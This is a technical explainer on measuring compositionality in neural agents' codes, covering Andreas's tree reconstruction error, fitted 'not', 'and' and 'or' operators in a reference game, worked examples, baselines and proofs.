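# Measuring compositionality in neural agents' representations by fitting compositional models

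## What it means to fit a compositional model to an agent's representations

A language or other code is compositional if the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Human languages are mostly compositional. Neural networks also produce codes, such as the messages that two networks learn to exchange or the lists of numbers inside a single network. Nobody writes these codes by hand, so we have to measure whether they are compositional. One family of methods does this by adjusting the parts of an explicitly compositional model until it matches the network's codes as closely as it can, then measuring the remaining error.

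*Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) begins with a case like this one: a speaker network sees a blue triangle and sends the string "xxbb" to a listener network. One message isn't enough to tell whether "xx" means blue and "bb" means triangle. That reading becomes more plausible if the speaker sends "xxaa" for a blue square and "ccbb" for a green triangle, and less plausible if it sends "qzqz" for the blue square. Most codes that networks learn fall in between, with a pattern and many exceptions, so the useful question is how compositional a code is.

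### Agents, games and derivations

The speaker and the listener are agents, meaning trained networks that send or receive messages, or that act to complete a task. They train on a reference game, which goes back to a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, count 181 publications on the languages that arise in such settings. Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026), in their survey of the field, *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, describe two versions of the game, in which the listener either picks the target from a set that also contains distractors or reconstructs it from the message alone.

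The symbols mean nothing when training starts. Both agents receive a reward when the listener succeeds, so they develop conventions that help it succeed. But the reward doesn't require the symbols to work like words. With a hundred objects and at least a hundred possible messages, the speaker could give each object its own arbitrary label, the listener could memorise the list, and the pair would succeed every time.

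A representation is the code that a network produces for an input. It can be a message such as "xxbb", or the vector of activations inside the speaker just before it sends a message. To test whether a representation reflects the structure of the input, we need a description of that structure. Andreas uses a derivation, which is a tree that shows how the input breaks down into primitives (basic concepts that are not divided further). A red circle beside a blue square has the derivation ((red, circle), (blue, square)). The derivations come from an oracle, usually the experimenter, who generated the pictures and therefore knows what is in them.

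### The condition

With these pieces in place, compositionality becomes an equation. Write f for the network's mapping from inputs to representations, and let x be an input whose derivation joins those of a and b. The mapping is compositional if there is an operation * on representations such that, for every such x,

f(x) = f(a) * f(b).

Andreas credits this formalization to the logician Richard Montague's work in 1970. The principle behind it is older and is usually attributed to Gottlob Frege. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Frege to ChatGPT* that Frege never explicitly formulated it, though his student Rudolf Carnap did.

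A map that satisfies the equation is a homomorphism, meaning that it preserves operations. The logarithm is a familiar example, since the logarithm of a product equals the sum of the logarithms. Likewise, there are two ways to get a code from "blue" and "triangle". One combines the concepts first and encodes the blue triangle, and the other encodes each concept separately and joins the codes with *. If both always give the same code, the encoding preserves the structure of the input. Replacing the triangle with a square then changes only the shape's contribution to the code. Somebody who knows *, and the codes for "blue" and "square", can work out the code for a blue square without ever having encountered one.

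The equation is hard to apply to a network for two reasons. A speaker that has only seen coloured shapes has produced no code for plain "blue", so f(blue) is unknown. The equation also rarely holds exactly. Andreas handles both problems by treating the codes of the primitives as unknowns and searching for the values that make the composed codes match the real ones as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch, called the tree reconstruction error in his version, measures how far the network is from compositional.

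### Five choices

That recipe leaves five things for the experimenter to decide, and the answer can turn on any of them.

In a reference game, the agent's messages are the obvious representations to model, but a compositional model can also be fitted to any layer of its network. Layers differ, so a fit at one layer is evidence only about that layer. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested how well sums of attribute contributions account for the vectors that represent words, sentences and entries in knowledge graphs. The compositional signal grew stronger later in training and in deeper layers, then declined at the top layer of the transformer-based model.

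The result also depends on the oracle structure, meaning the concepts the experimenter chooses and how they combine. A code is compositional with respect to a particular set of concepts, and the agents' set may differ from the experimenter's. Suppose the objects vary in colour, shape and size, and the speaker has one arbitrary symbol for each pairing of colour and shape plus a separate symbol for size. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) treats this as fusion of two attributes into one, and notes that a language can be compositional with respect to the fused set. Under a model with three separate attributes, the same language would count as a failure. The derivation also has to record how the concepts are related, such as which object is on top when a red ball sits on a brown table.

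The experimenter has to commit to a limited composition function, the rule written as * above, because an unrestricted one can fit any code. Andreas proves that if every input has its own derivation, some composition function brings the error to zero by storing the right answer for each pair of parts. But the rule can also be too limited. Addition ignores order and grouping, so it assigns the same code to a green square with a blue triangle as to a green triangle with a blue square. If a fit by addition fails on such scenes, the code may lack reusable parts, or it may combine them in a way that addition can't express.

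The distance function determines which differences between the compositional model's predictions and the agent's representations count as errors. For strings, it can count the positions where two messages differ. For vectors, a common choice is cosine distance, which compares directions and ignores lengths. If an agent used only the length of its vectors to signal size, cosine distance would not measure errors in size.

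The last choice is what to compare the error with, and it is the easiest to skip. An error of 0.2 means nothing by itself. A speaker that sends the same message whatever it sees is easy to imitate, and Andreas found that many of the low-error languages in his experiments came from trivial strategies like this. Fits to vectors can mislead in a similar way. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) construct a two-dimensional code that carries no information about one of its two concepts. A model that adds up one contribution per concept still reaches an R² of 0.991, where R² is the share of the variation in the codes that the fit accounts for. The score is high because the other concept dominates the variation. Rescaling the codes so that every direction varies equally lowers it to 0.564, which is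 still far above zero even though the code omits one of the two concepts.

The error therefore needs to be compared with other measurements. One option is the score that the same procedure gives on randomly paired data. Another is a test on held-out combinations, where the model must predict codes for pairings of familiar concepts that were not used in the fit, as Guo and colleagues require of their model. The comparison should also include the agents' success at their task, which helps identify a speaker that sends only one message.

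### Readable, compositional, used

People often confuse three claims about a concept such as "blue". The first is that the concept is readable, meaning that a simple classifier can recover it from the code. The second is that the code is compositional, meaning that "blue" makes a reusable contribution to it. The third is that the agent uses that contribution when it acts. The first claim doesn't imply the second, and the second doesn't imply the third.

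Here is a small invented code that is perfectly readable and does not decompose into a colour part plus a shape part.

| Input | Actual code | Best sum of a colour part and a shape part |
|---|---|---|
| blue triangle | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| blue square | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| red triangle | (−1, 1) | (−3, 1) |
| red square | (−9, −1) | (−7, −1) |

The sign of the first number gives the colour and the sign of the second gives the shape, so a classifier for either concept can score 100%. But going from blue to red lowers the first number by 2 for a triangle and by 10 for a square, so no single colour contribution can fit both shapes. The least-squares fit misses every code by 2 and gives the blue square's first number the sign for red.

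How well a classifier can read a property from the representations can also depend on which objects it was trained on. A shape classifier trained only on the red objects, with its boundary midway between their two codes, will rely heavily on the first number, because red triangles and red squares differ most in that number. It will then misclassify the blue square as a triangle. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes a test neuroscientists use for this, in which they train a decoder under some experimental conditions and test it under others. This is a harder test than using fresh trials from the same conditions.

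Uselis and colleagues construct further examples in which classification is perfect but the R² of the sum-of-parts model ranges from 0.32 to 0.83. Constructed examples show only what is possible. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tests whether the step from "two" to "three" points in a consistent direction in 46 trained networks that turn images into vectors. Within one kind of picture (dots, fingers, handwritten digits or spheres), the direction was more consistent than a random baseline in every case. Between kinds of picture, it beat the baseline in only 46.9% of cases. A shared direction is a weaker requirement than a shared contribution, because the length of the step may vary. For example, the colour change in the table has a constant direction, but the sum-of-parts model still fails.

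Even if a compositional model fits an agent's representations well, the agent may not use their compositional structure. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models*, a 2018 paper on reading information out of brain activity, describes the same limit for linear decoders. If a linear decoder succeeds, a downstream neuron could read out the same information, but this doesn't show that any neuron does. Russin and colleagues illustrate the problem for compositional codes with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans, which has ten names and ten predicates and hence a hundred sentences. A speaker might know twenty words and a rule for combining them, or might know a hundred separate facts, one per sentence. The speaker would say exactly the same things in either case, and a compositional model would fit the language perfectly.

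Evans thought one could still tell the two speakers apart by teaching a new name in one sentence and checking whether the speaker understands it in the others. With networks, one can also replace the supposed "blue" part of a code with the "red" part and watch what the agent does. The issue is especially clear in reference games because two agents share each code. A model fitted to the messages describes how the speaker produces them, but as Bailey and colleagues observe, it does not establish whether the listener breaks them down in the same way.

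### Why fit a model at all

The traditional alternative is to print a table of inputs and messages and look for patterns, much as a linguist might with an undocumented language. Bailey and colleagues call this speculative, but they found visual analysis in 20 of the studies they reviewed. It is a good source of guesses, but people are very good at finding patterns, and two readers may find different ones. Andreas also complains, with some justice, that manual analyses take a long time and that others can't reproduce them.

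The standard numerical alternative is topographic similarity, which is the correlation, across pairs of inputs, between how different the inputs are and how different their messages are. It is high when similar inputs get similar messages. Computing it takes little computation and requires neither a derivation tree nor a composition function, but it has well-known problems. Synonyms and free word order lower the score, and negation changes a meaning completely while barely changing the message. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) argues that many existing measures have failed to detect the compositionality of emergent languages because of this kind of variation.

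A fitted model that allows only one code per primitive will also count a synonym as an error. But unlike a correlation between distances, a fitted model specifies the parts and the rule, shows which inputs break the pattern, and predicts messages for new inputs. Bailey and colleagues nonetheless want the field to converge on topographic similarity and tests of generalization, partly because fits in the style of Andreas need an oracle, which realistic images seldom come with. That is a fair objection to these fits in their usual form.

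Fixed contributions make a network easier to interpret. If ten colours and ten shapes each make one, twenty parts describe a hundred codes, and what one learns about "blue" from triangles also applies to squares. If "blue" can be decoded but its contribution varies with shape, a detector built on triangles may fail on squares, and an edit that turns blue triangles red may have a different effect on a blue square.

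Some evidence also links compositional structure to better performance on new combinations. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, trained small transformers on commands such as "jump twice" and fitted rules that predict the code of a phrase from the codes of its parts. Across networks trained with varying amounts of noise, the error of these rules tracked accuracy on held-out commands with an R² of 0.73, and adding a penalty on the error during training raised that accuracy (p = 0.023). The second result would matter more because it comes from an intervention, but the penalty treats the average of the network's codes for "jump" and "twice" as the code of "jump twice". A rule that averages its two inputs would satisfy the penalty whatever the network had learned, so it is hard to attribute the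 gain to a more compositional code.

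## Message vectors in a reference game and fitted operators for "not", "and" and "or"

In Andreas's 2019 method, the experimenter chooses a kind of rule for combining parts and then searches for the codes of the parts. In *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) instead started with the codes that a network produced for descriptions like "red" and "not red" and searched for a rule that turns one into the other.

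### The game and the network

The game comes from *Learning Distributions over Logical Forms for Referring Expression Generation* (FitzGerald, Artzi and Zettlemoyer, 2013), a study of how people refer to groups of objects. The researchers circled some of the toys in a photograph and asked online workers to complete the sentence "Please pick up". Twenty people described each set of circled toys, in quite different ways. For one scene with eleven objects, some listed colours ("the green, red, orange and yellow toys") and others ruled things out ("everything that is not brown or blue"). The researchers then translated the descriptions into logical forms, which are formulas that specify which objects a description is true of. An automatic parser with a precision of about 95% translated most of them.

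Andreas and Klein use 4,170 of these descriptions, covering 273 instances of the game. In their version, a speaker sees a scene of 1 to 20 objects with their attributes and knows which objects are the targets. The listener sees only the scene and has to mark the targets.

The speaker is an encoder, a recurrent network that reads the scene and the target marks and outputs 64 numbers. These numbers are the whole message, so it has no symbols that could be divided into words. The listener is a decoder, a smaller network that takes the message and the features of one object at a time and answers yes or no for each. The two networks train together on randomly generated scenes, without any human descriptions, and reach nearly perfect accuracy.

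### Matching a vector with a description

High accuracy doesn't show what a message means. Suppose a scene contains only red and blue toys, and the red ones are the targets. "The red toys" and "everything but the blue toys" both pick out the targets, so a correct choice is consistent with either meaning. The two descriptions pick out different objects in a scene that also has a green toy. If the decoder receives the same 64 numbers there and picks the green toy, the message behaves like "everything but the blue toys".

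Andreas and Klein turn this into a general test of whether a message vector matches a human description. They sample other scenes from the dataset and record which objects in each scene the description is true of, then do the same for the message. They evaluate the description using its logical form, and the message by running the decoder on each scene with the vector held fixed. The two match if they are true of exactly the same objects in every sampled scene. The idea comes from truth-conditional semantics, which identifies the meaning of a sentence with the conditions under which it is true.

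The comparison uses only what the decoder does, so the method needs no word labels inside the network. Nobody has to find a unit that stands for "red" or train a classifier to detect it. The wording of a description doesn't matter either. In Andreas and Klein's example, "not the red squares" and "not red or not square" have different formulas but the same table. The test is approximate in one direction, because two descriptions with different meanings will also share a table if no sampled scene contains an object that fits only one of them.

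*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) had used a probabilistic test related to this one to translate between network messages and English. Two messages match to the extent that they lead a listener to the same beliefs about what the speaker saw, across the contexts in which the speaker would use them. This method didn't require anyone who speaks both languages, but it treated each message as a whole.

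Andreas and Klein first used the table test to check whether the network's messages mean what people's descriptions mean. On test scenes, the decoder's answers agreed with the most common human description on 92% of objects. They agreed on every object in 63% of scenes and on the whole table for 35% of messages. The "literal" prediction that the decoder accepts only exact copies of the original targets reached 74%, 27% and 5%. So the messages generalize beyond the objects in the original scene, often as a person's description would, but about two thirds of them differ somewhere from the most common human description.

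### Fitting "not"

To fit negation, Andreas and Klein collect pairs of vectors from the training set. In each pair, one vector v matches a description such as "red", and the other, v′, matches its negation, "not red". They then look for a single matrix N, with 64 rows and 64 columns, that makes

Σ ‖Nv − v′‖²

as small as possible, where the sum runs over all the pairs. The same N has to serve for "red", "green squares" and everything else.

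Here is an invented example with two numbers per message instead of 64. Let "red" be (2, 1) and "not red" be (−2, 1), and let "square" be (−1, 2) and "not square" be (1, 2). The matrix that flips the sign of the first number and leaves the second unchanged fits both pairs exactly. If "blue circle" is (3, 2), that matrix predicts (−3, 2) for "not blue circle". One can then feed (−3, 2) to the decoder and check whether it picks everything except the blue circles.

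The exact fit in this example doesn't by itself show that negation has a regular effect. In two dimensions, some matrix will send any two vectors to any other two, as long as the starting vectors don't lie on one line through zero. Similarly, a 64-by-64 matrix can fit 64 pairs perfectly even if negation has no regular effect. Andreas and Klein don't report how many pairs they used, so we can't tell how tightly the data constrained N, and the evidence has to come from the test set.

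There they take vectors that match a known description, apply N, and compare the decoder's answers with the negated formula. This step doesn't use v′, so the test also works for descriptions whose negation the encoder never sent. The results for all three operations are below, as percentages.

| Operation | Prediction of the decoder's answers | Objects | Whole scenes | Whole tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
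| Not | Random | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Not | Literal | 50 | 12 | 3 |
| Not | Logical negation | 97 | 81 | 45 |
| Or | Random | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Or | Literal | 58 | 9 | 1 |
| Or | Logical disjunction | 92 | 54 | 19 |
| And | Random | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| And | Literal | 81 | 19 | 1 |
| And | Logical conjunction | 90 | 56 | 37 |

For negation, 97% is impressive because an untransformed vector would get every object wrong, since it matches the description that N is supposed to negate. But the table lacks a constant-answer baseline, which I expect would matter. "Not green squares" is true of most toys, so an operator that turned every message into "pick everything" could agree on many objects. The figures for whole scenes and whole tables are harder to reach that way, and they are also well above the baselines. Andreas and Klein also don't include a matrix fitted to randomly paired vectors, which would be another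 useful control.

They also plot the vectors along the two directions in which they vary most. The predicted negations land close to the real ones, and negation looks roughly like a reflection through a central point. The game did not require the agents to represent negation this way. By contrast, *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* (2020) studies negation games in which the agents have fewer symbols than situations to report and can succeed every time only if they use a special negation symbol.

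Networks that learn from human language seem to handle "not" differently. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured the step from "X" to "not X" in the text encoder of a model that matches captions with images. The steps for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction, and were only 31% as long as a typical vector. This is closer to a modest shift in a shared direction than to a reflection, which would move different concepts in different directions. In an example from *NSFL* (2026), which studies similar encoders, "dog but not giraffe" received a matching score of 0.26 and "dog and giraffe" received 0.27. The difference from the toy game probably comes from training, since a listener that ignored "not" in that game would fail constantly.

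Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Language Models Process Negation* that a shared shift can't fully account for negation. In the language models they examined, a single direction separated "Y" from "not Y" almost perfectly by the fourth layer. But "not gas" has to lead to "solid" and "not in Asia" to somewhere like America, and adding the same vector to both phrases doesn't explain how. They found that middle layers build a new representation for the negated phrase. The matrix N can represent more than a fixed shift, because the change it makes depends on the vector it acts on.

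### Fitting "and" and "or"

Conjunction and disjunction take two descriptions, so Andreas and Klein collect triples. For "and", v might match "red", v′ "square" and v″ "red and square". They fit a matrix M that minimizes

Σ ‖Mv + Mv′ − v″‖²,

and do the same for "or" with its own triples. Both inputs go through the same matrix because the order of the two descriptions makes no difference to the meaning.

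The results are weaker than for negation. For "and", agreement on single objects is 90%, but the literal prediction already reaches 81%. Conjunctions tend to pick out few objects, so a prediction of mostly "no" will often be right. Matches on the whole table are better evidence, and these occur in 37% of cases, against 1% for the literal prediction. For "or", the whole table matches in only 19% of cases, although agreement on single objects is 92%. Andreas and Klein conclude that these operations have counterparts in the network's code, but that a linear map doesn't approximate them well everywhere.

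Operators of this form can't be exact if each description has only one vector. "Red or red" means "red", so an exact M would satisfy Mv + Mv = v. M would then halve every vector, and "or" would average its two inputs. "Red and red" also means "red", so "and" would average its inputs too, and "red or square" would get the same vector as "red and square". The operators can therefore work only approximately, to the extent that the decoder tolerates the errors or different vectors share a meaning.

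### The decoder's part in the result

The operator tests change a message and check what the listener does with it, so they test more than how well the vectors fit. The listener's decoder treats a vector produced by N much as it would treat a real negated message, so the regularity affects how the listener interprets messages. This doesn't show that the encoder uses N, because the encoder could compute the message for "not red" directly from the scene and the target marks, without first computing one for "red".

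The decoder also makes negation easier to find. A speaker could have no separate code for colour or shape and instead send a long list with one entry for each kind of object, +1 for "pick it" and −1 for "leave it". A very simple matrix can negate any such message perfectly by reversing every sign, yet no part of the list is a reusable piece for "red". A decoder that makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each object may well encourage messages like these. A successful N is therefore good evidence that negation has a regular effect on messages, but weak evidence about how the messages for "red" and "green squares" are put together.

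The choice of pairs also limits the result. The percentages cover only vectors whose whole table matches some human description or its logical equivalent. This excludes messages that follow a rule no person used, and those may be the ones on which N would fail.

### Held-out scenes and held-out descriptions

Andreas and Klein fit N and M on vectors from the training set and score them on vectors from the test set, so the messages in the test are new. But the paper doesn't say whether the descriptions are new too. The pair "red" and "not red" could be used to fit N, and a different vector for "red", from a different scene, could then appear in the test. The 97% may therefore combine results for descriptions used to fit N with results for new descriptions, and the paper doesn't separate the two.

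Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, ran the stricter test on a different kind of agent. Their teacher describes a set of shapes to a student in strings of symbols. The concepts include simple ones, such as "red", and combinations. Mu and Goodman trained small networks to produce the message for "red and triangle" from the messages for "red" and "triangle". They left 20% of the "and" and "or" concepts out of this fit, though the agents had trained on all 312 concepts.

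When teacher and student saw different examples of a concept, the student reached 82% accuracy with composed messages for the fitted concepts and 70% for the held-out ones. The teacher's own messages gave 88% and 84%, so most of the drop on held-out concepts comes from the fitted operators. Using the message for the most similar concept gave 56% on the held-out set, where chance was 50%. The operators therefore generalize to new combinations, but less well than a test on the fitted concepts alone would suggest. They are also much more flexible than a matrix, and what they learn need not resemble grammar. In one case, the teacher's message for "green and triangle" reused symbols from its message for "green" but none from its message for "triangle".

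Mu and Goodman also apply one operator to the output of another. To compose a message for "not red and not triangle", they first produce messages for "not red" and "not triangle", then pass both to the operator for "and". Andreas and Klein leave open what happens when operators are stacked. Stacking would be a demanding test of their matrices because the correct results follow from logic. Applying N twice should restore the original meaning, and negating "red and square" should give a message that the decoder treats like "not red or not square".

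## Tree reconstruction error and how it is computed

To fit their operator for "not", Andreas and Klein needed messages the speaker had sent for both "red" and "not red". Tree reconstruction error (TRE), a measure Andreas introduced in 2019, doesn't need messages for the separate parts, because the fit estimates representations of the parts from the codes of whole objects.

### The definition

The method starts from the codes f(x) that a network produces for n inputs, and a derivation D(x) for each input. The experimenter also chooses a composition function * and a distance δ, which should be zero only when two codes are identical. The compositional model f̂ has one unknown vector ηᵢ for each primitive dᵢ, and it builds every other code recursively:

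f̂(dᵢ) = ηᵢ

f̂((d, d′)) = f̂(d) * f̂(d′)

For the derivation ((red, circle), (blue, square)), the second line applies three times. It combines "red" with "circle", then "blue" with "square", and finally the two results with each other. Fitting the model means choosing the vectors η that make

Σ δ(f(x), f̂(D(x)))

as small as possible, where the sum runs over all the inputs. The TRE of a single input is the distance δ(f(x), f̂(D(x))) that remains after the fit, and the TRE of the dataset is the average of these distances. The network itself doesn't change at any point, since its codes serve only as data.

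The composition function can be fixed or learned. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (2020) gives addition as an example of a fixed function and a linear transformation as an example of a learned one. If the function is learned, the optimiser adjusts its parameters together with the primitive vectors.

One can also take the codes of the parts as given and fit only the rule that combines them. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) does this for language models, which produce a code for any phrase, including the parts of a longer one. This answers a different question, which is whether the codes the parts have on their own combine to give the code of the whole. Suppose a network's codes for blue objects all share the same "blue" component, but its code for the word "blue" alone is unrelated to that component. A fit that searches for the parts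 will find the shared component, while a fit that uses the code of the lone word may miss it.

### Fitting vectors and fitting messages

When the codes are vectors, Andreas solves the problem by gradient descent. The procedure gives each primitive a starting vector, composes a prediction for every input by following its derivation, and adds up the distances between the predictions and the real codes. It then calculates how a small change to each primitive vector would affect the total, adjusts the vectors slightly to reduce it, and repeats until the total stops falling.

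With addition and squared Euclidean distance, fitting the primitive vectors is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. With cosine distance or a learned rule, gradient descent can get stuck at a suboptimal solution, which makes the reported TRE too high. Running it several times from different starting vectors reduces this risk.

Messages made of symbols need an extra step because an "a" can't be changed gradually into a "b". Andreas first writes each symbol as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for that symbol and a 0 for every other symbol. A message then becomes a table with one row per position. He measures the distance between two tables with L1, which adds up the absolute differences between their entries. Each wrong symbol adds 2 to the distance, because the entries for the correct symbol and the wrong one each differ by 1.

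He then lets the entries for the primitives take any value, so that "square" might be half a "c" and half a "d". These fractional counts can change gradually, which makes gradient descent possible again. His composition function for messages is

θ * θ′ = Aθ + Bθ′,

where A and B are matrices that the optimiser also fits. They act on the rows of the tables, so they can move symbols between positions but can't turn one symbol into another. Concatenation is a special case, in which A puts the first part's symbol in the first position and B puts the second part's symbol in the second.

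Because counts can be fractional, the best fit can be a set of parts that no speaker could send. Suppose three messages use c, d and e where the model needs a single symbol for "square". Choosing any one of these symbols gets the other two messages wrong by 2 each, for a total error of 4. Giving "square" a count of zero for every symbol gets each message wrong by only 1, for a total of 3.

### Four messages worked by hand

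Suppose a speaker sends these messages:

| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Red | ab | ac |
| Blue | db | dd |

If the rule is concatenation, with the colour's symbol first and the shape's second, then setting red = "a", blue = "d" and circle = "b" reproduces those parts of the messages exactly. Only "square" is inconsistent, because the speaker expresses it as "c" for the red square and "d" for the blue one.

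| Choice for "square" | Error for red square | Error for blue square | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "c" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "d" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Half "c", half "d" | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The smallest total error is 2, because for any vector s we use for "square", its distances from "c" and "d" add up to at least the distance between "c" and "d", which is 2. Dividing by the four inputs gives a TRE of 0.5.

The three choices have the same total error, so the score is unique but the fitted parts are not. This matters if one wants to use the parts to identify exceptions or predict messages for new objects. The blue square's message is the exception under the first fit, and the red square's is the exception under the second. If the speaker sends "eb" for a green circle, the first fit predicts "ec" for a green square and the second predicts "ed". If the speaker then sends "ec", the tie breaks, because choosing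 "c" still gives a total error of 2 and choosing "d" now gives 4. Squaring the errors would also break the original tie, in favour of the even mixture.

### What an error of zero means

Andreas proves two remarks about the definition. First, TRE is zero for every input if and only if the code is exactly compositional, meaning that f(x) = f(a) * f(b) whenever the derivation of x combines the derivations of a and b.

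Suppose the equation holds, and the network has produced one code for each primitive. Use those codes as the primitive vectors. The model then matches the network on the primitives, and the equation extends the match to pairs of primitives, to pairs of pairs, and so on up each tree. Every distance is zero, and no fit can do better than that. For the other direction, suppose every distance is zero. Then f̂(D(x)) = f(x) for every input, so

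f(x) = f̂(D(x)) = f̂(D(a)) * f̂(D(b)) = f(a) * f(b).

The proof assumes that the network has codes for the parts. If it has none, as with the four messages above, an error of zero means that some choice of codes for the parts would make the equation true.

The proof also requires that only identical codes have a distance of zero. Cosine distance, which Andreas uses in two of his studies, doesn't meet this requirement because it ignores length. Suppose a network encodes "red" as (2, 0), "square" as (0, 1) and "red square" as (1, 1). An additive model with red = (1, 0) and square = (0, 1) matches the direction of every code, so the TRE is zero. But the network's own codes for "red" and "square" add up to (2, 1), which points in a different direction from (1, 1).

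The second remark is the one that rules out an unrestricted composition function. If no two inputs share a derivation, the proof simply defines f(a) * f(b) to be f(x), which brings TRE to zero. For the four messages, this rule is a lookup table with the entries red * circle = "ab", red * square = "ac", blue * circle = "db" and blue * square = "dd". It would fit any other four messages just as well. (The construction has one small gap. If the network gives "red" and "blue" the same code but encodes red circles and blue circles differently, no function of the parts' codes can produce both results.)

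Even a restricted rule can come close to a lookup table if it is nonlinear and has many parameters.

### Constant codes, scale and distance

Restricting the rule doesn't exclude every trivial solution. If a speaker sends "aa" for every object, setting every colour and shape to "a" reproduces its messages perfectly. Addition also fits a constant vector c perfectly if every input has two primitives, since each can contribute c/2. These perfect fits are consistent with the definition of compositionality, which requires the parts to determine the whole but doesn't require different inputs to have different codes.

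Less extreme cases are harder to notice. A speaker that sends "ab" for everything red and "db" for everything blue also has a TRE of zero, although its messages contain no information about shape.

Scores above zero are also hard to interpret because some distances depend on the scale of the codes. If we multiply every code by 10 and fit by addition, the best primitive vectors also grow by a factor of 10, and so does TRE under L1 or Euclidean distance. Cosine distance ignores scale, but a large component that all the codes share can make almost any additive fit look excellent. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine distance of 1, but adding 10 to every entry gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have a cosine distance of about 0.005.

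The choice of distance can change which of two networks looks more compositional. In *Multimodal Generative Models for Compositional Representation Learning*, Wu and Goodman (2019) used TRE to test whether image models learn more compositional codes when they train on captions as well as images. The images showed coloured geometric shapes. Wu and Goodman fitted a vector for each colour, shape, size and coordinate, combined these into objects with either a linear operator or a small neural network, and averaged the object vectors to represent a scene. The image-only models were a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress and reconstruct images, and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

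| Model | Linear, Euclidean | Linear, L1 | Three-layer, Euclidean | Three-layer, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, images only | 4.47 | 21.5 | 2.61 | 12.7 |
| GAN, images only | 4.61 | 19.5 | 2.24 | 10.5 |
| VAE with captions | 3.69 | 16.2 | 1.84 | 8.7 |
| GAN with captions | 2.05 | 10.4 | 1.62 | 8.2 |

With the linear operator, the image-only VAE has a lower error than the image-only GAN under Euclidean distance but a higher one under L1. The three-layer operator lowers every error, and it cuts the image-only VAE's Euclidean error by about 40%, even though the codes are the same. The advantage of training with captions holds across these changes in operator and distance, so it is much more reliable than any single number in the table. However, raw distances depend on vector length, which may also differ between the models.

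The scores are easier to interpret when compared with those of random pairings. The four messages can be assigned to the four objects in 24 ways. With the rule kept fixed, the average TRE over all 24 is 1.5, so the speaker's 0.5 is a third of what chance would give. But 4 of the 24 assignments, or one in six, reach 0.5, so four messages are too few to establish much.

Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm (2019), in *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning*, divide TRE by the TRE for randomly assigned attributes, because some networks produce codes that are easy to decompose regardless of the attributes. They trained image encoders on photographs of birds, animals and scenes, fitted the codes as sums of attribute vectors, and tested how well the encoders could be used to classify categories absent from training. The ratio was 0.64 for one self-supervised method and 1.06 for a VAE, using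 the smaller encoder on birds. Encoders with lower ratios tended to have higher accuracy on new categories, and the correlation between ratio and accuracy was −0.90 for birds, −0.60 for animals and −0.30 for scenes. They suggest that the relationship is weakest for scenes because the scene attributes are averaged over a whole category and may not apply to a given photograph.

A ratio above 1 means that the real attributes fit worse than random ones. The ratio reached 1.40 for the VAE on animals. This may be because real attributes overlap. Most animals that swim also live near water, so using both attributes gives the fit little more freedom than using one, whereas random attributes rarely overlap this much. A fairer baseline would keep the real lists of attributes and shuffle which animal gets which list.

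### Distances between codes and distances between trees

Topographic similarity measures whether similar inputs have similar codes. Andreas proves a result that connects this idea to TRE, using the tree edit distance Δ between derivations. Δ is the smallest total of the changes needed to make two derivations match, where replacing one primitive with another counts as 1 and removing a branch counts as the number of primitives in it. For example, Δ is 1 for (red, circle) and (red, square), and 2 for (red, circle) and (blue, square).

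If every input has a TRE of at most ε, then for any two inputs x and x′ with derivations d and d′,

δ(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ Δ(d, d′) + 2ε.

This requires three conditions:

1. The fitted codes of any two primitives are at most 1 apart.
2. The fitted code of each primitive is at most 1 away from the identity element of *, which is the code that changes nothing when combined with another (zero, in the case of addition).
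3. The distance between two composed codes is at most the distance between their first parts plus the distance between their second parts.

The proof goes from f(x) to the model's prediction for x, then to the prediction for x′, and then to f(x′). The first and last steps are each at most ε. Under the conditions, each change to a tree moves the predicted code by no more than the change adds to Δ, so the middle step is at most Δ. If the primitives are more than 1 apart, one can first divide all the distances by a constant, which also rescales ε.

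The four messages reach the bound exactly. Halving the L1 distance, so that a wrong symbol counts as 1, satisfies the first condition. The second condition matters only when a branch has to be removed, and these four trees all have the same shape. With the even mixture for "square", the largest error is 0.5. The red square and the blue square differ in one primitive, so the bound is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. Their messages, "ac" and "dd", differ in both positions, so the distance between them is also 2.

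The argument requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two points is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Cosine distance doesn't satisfy this. Two vectors at a right angle have a cosine distance of 1, but a vector halfway between them is only 0.29 from each. The bound therefore doesn't apply to the studies in which Andreas uses cosine distance.

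A low TRE also doesn't guarantee high topographic similarity, because the bound only limits how far apart codes can be, so very different derivations can have the same code. In Andreas's example, a perfectly compositional system represents arithmetic expressions by their results, so "1 + 3" and "2 + 2" both have the code 4 even though they share no numbers.

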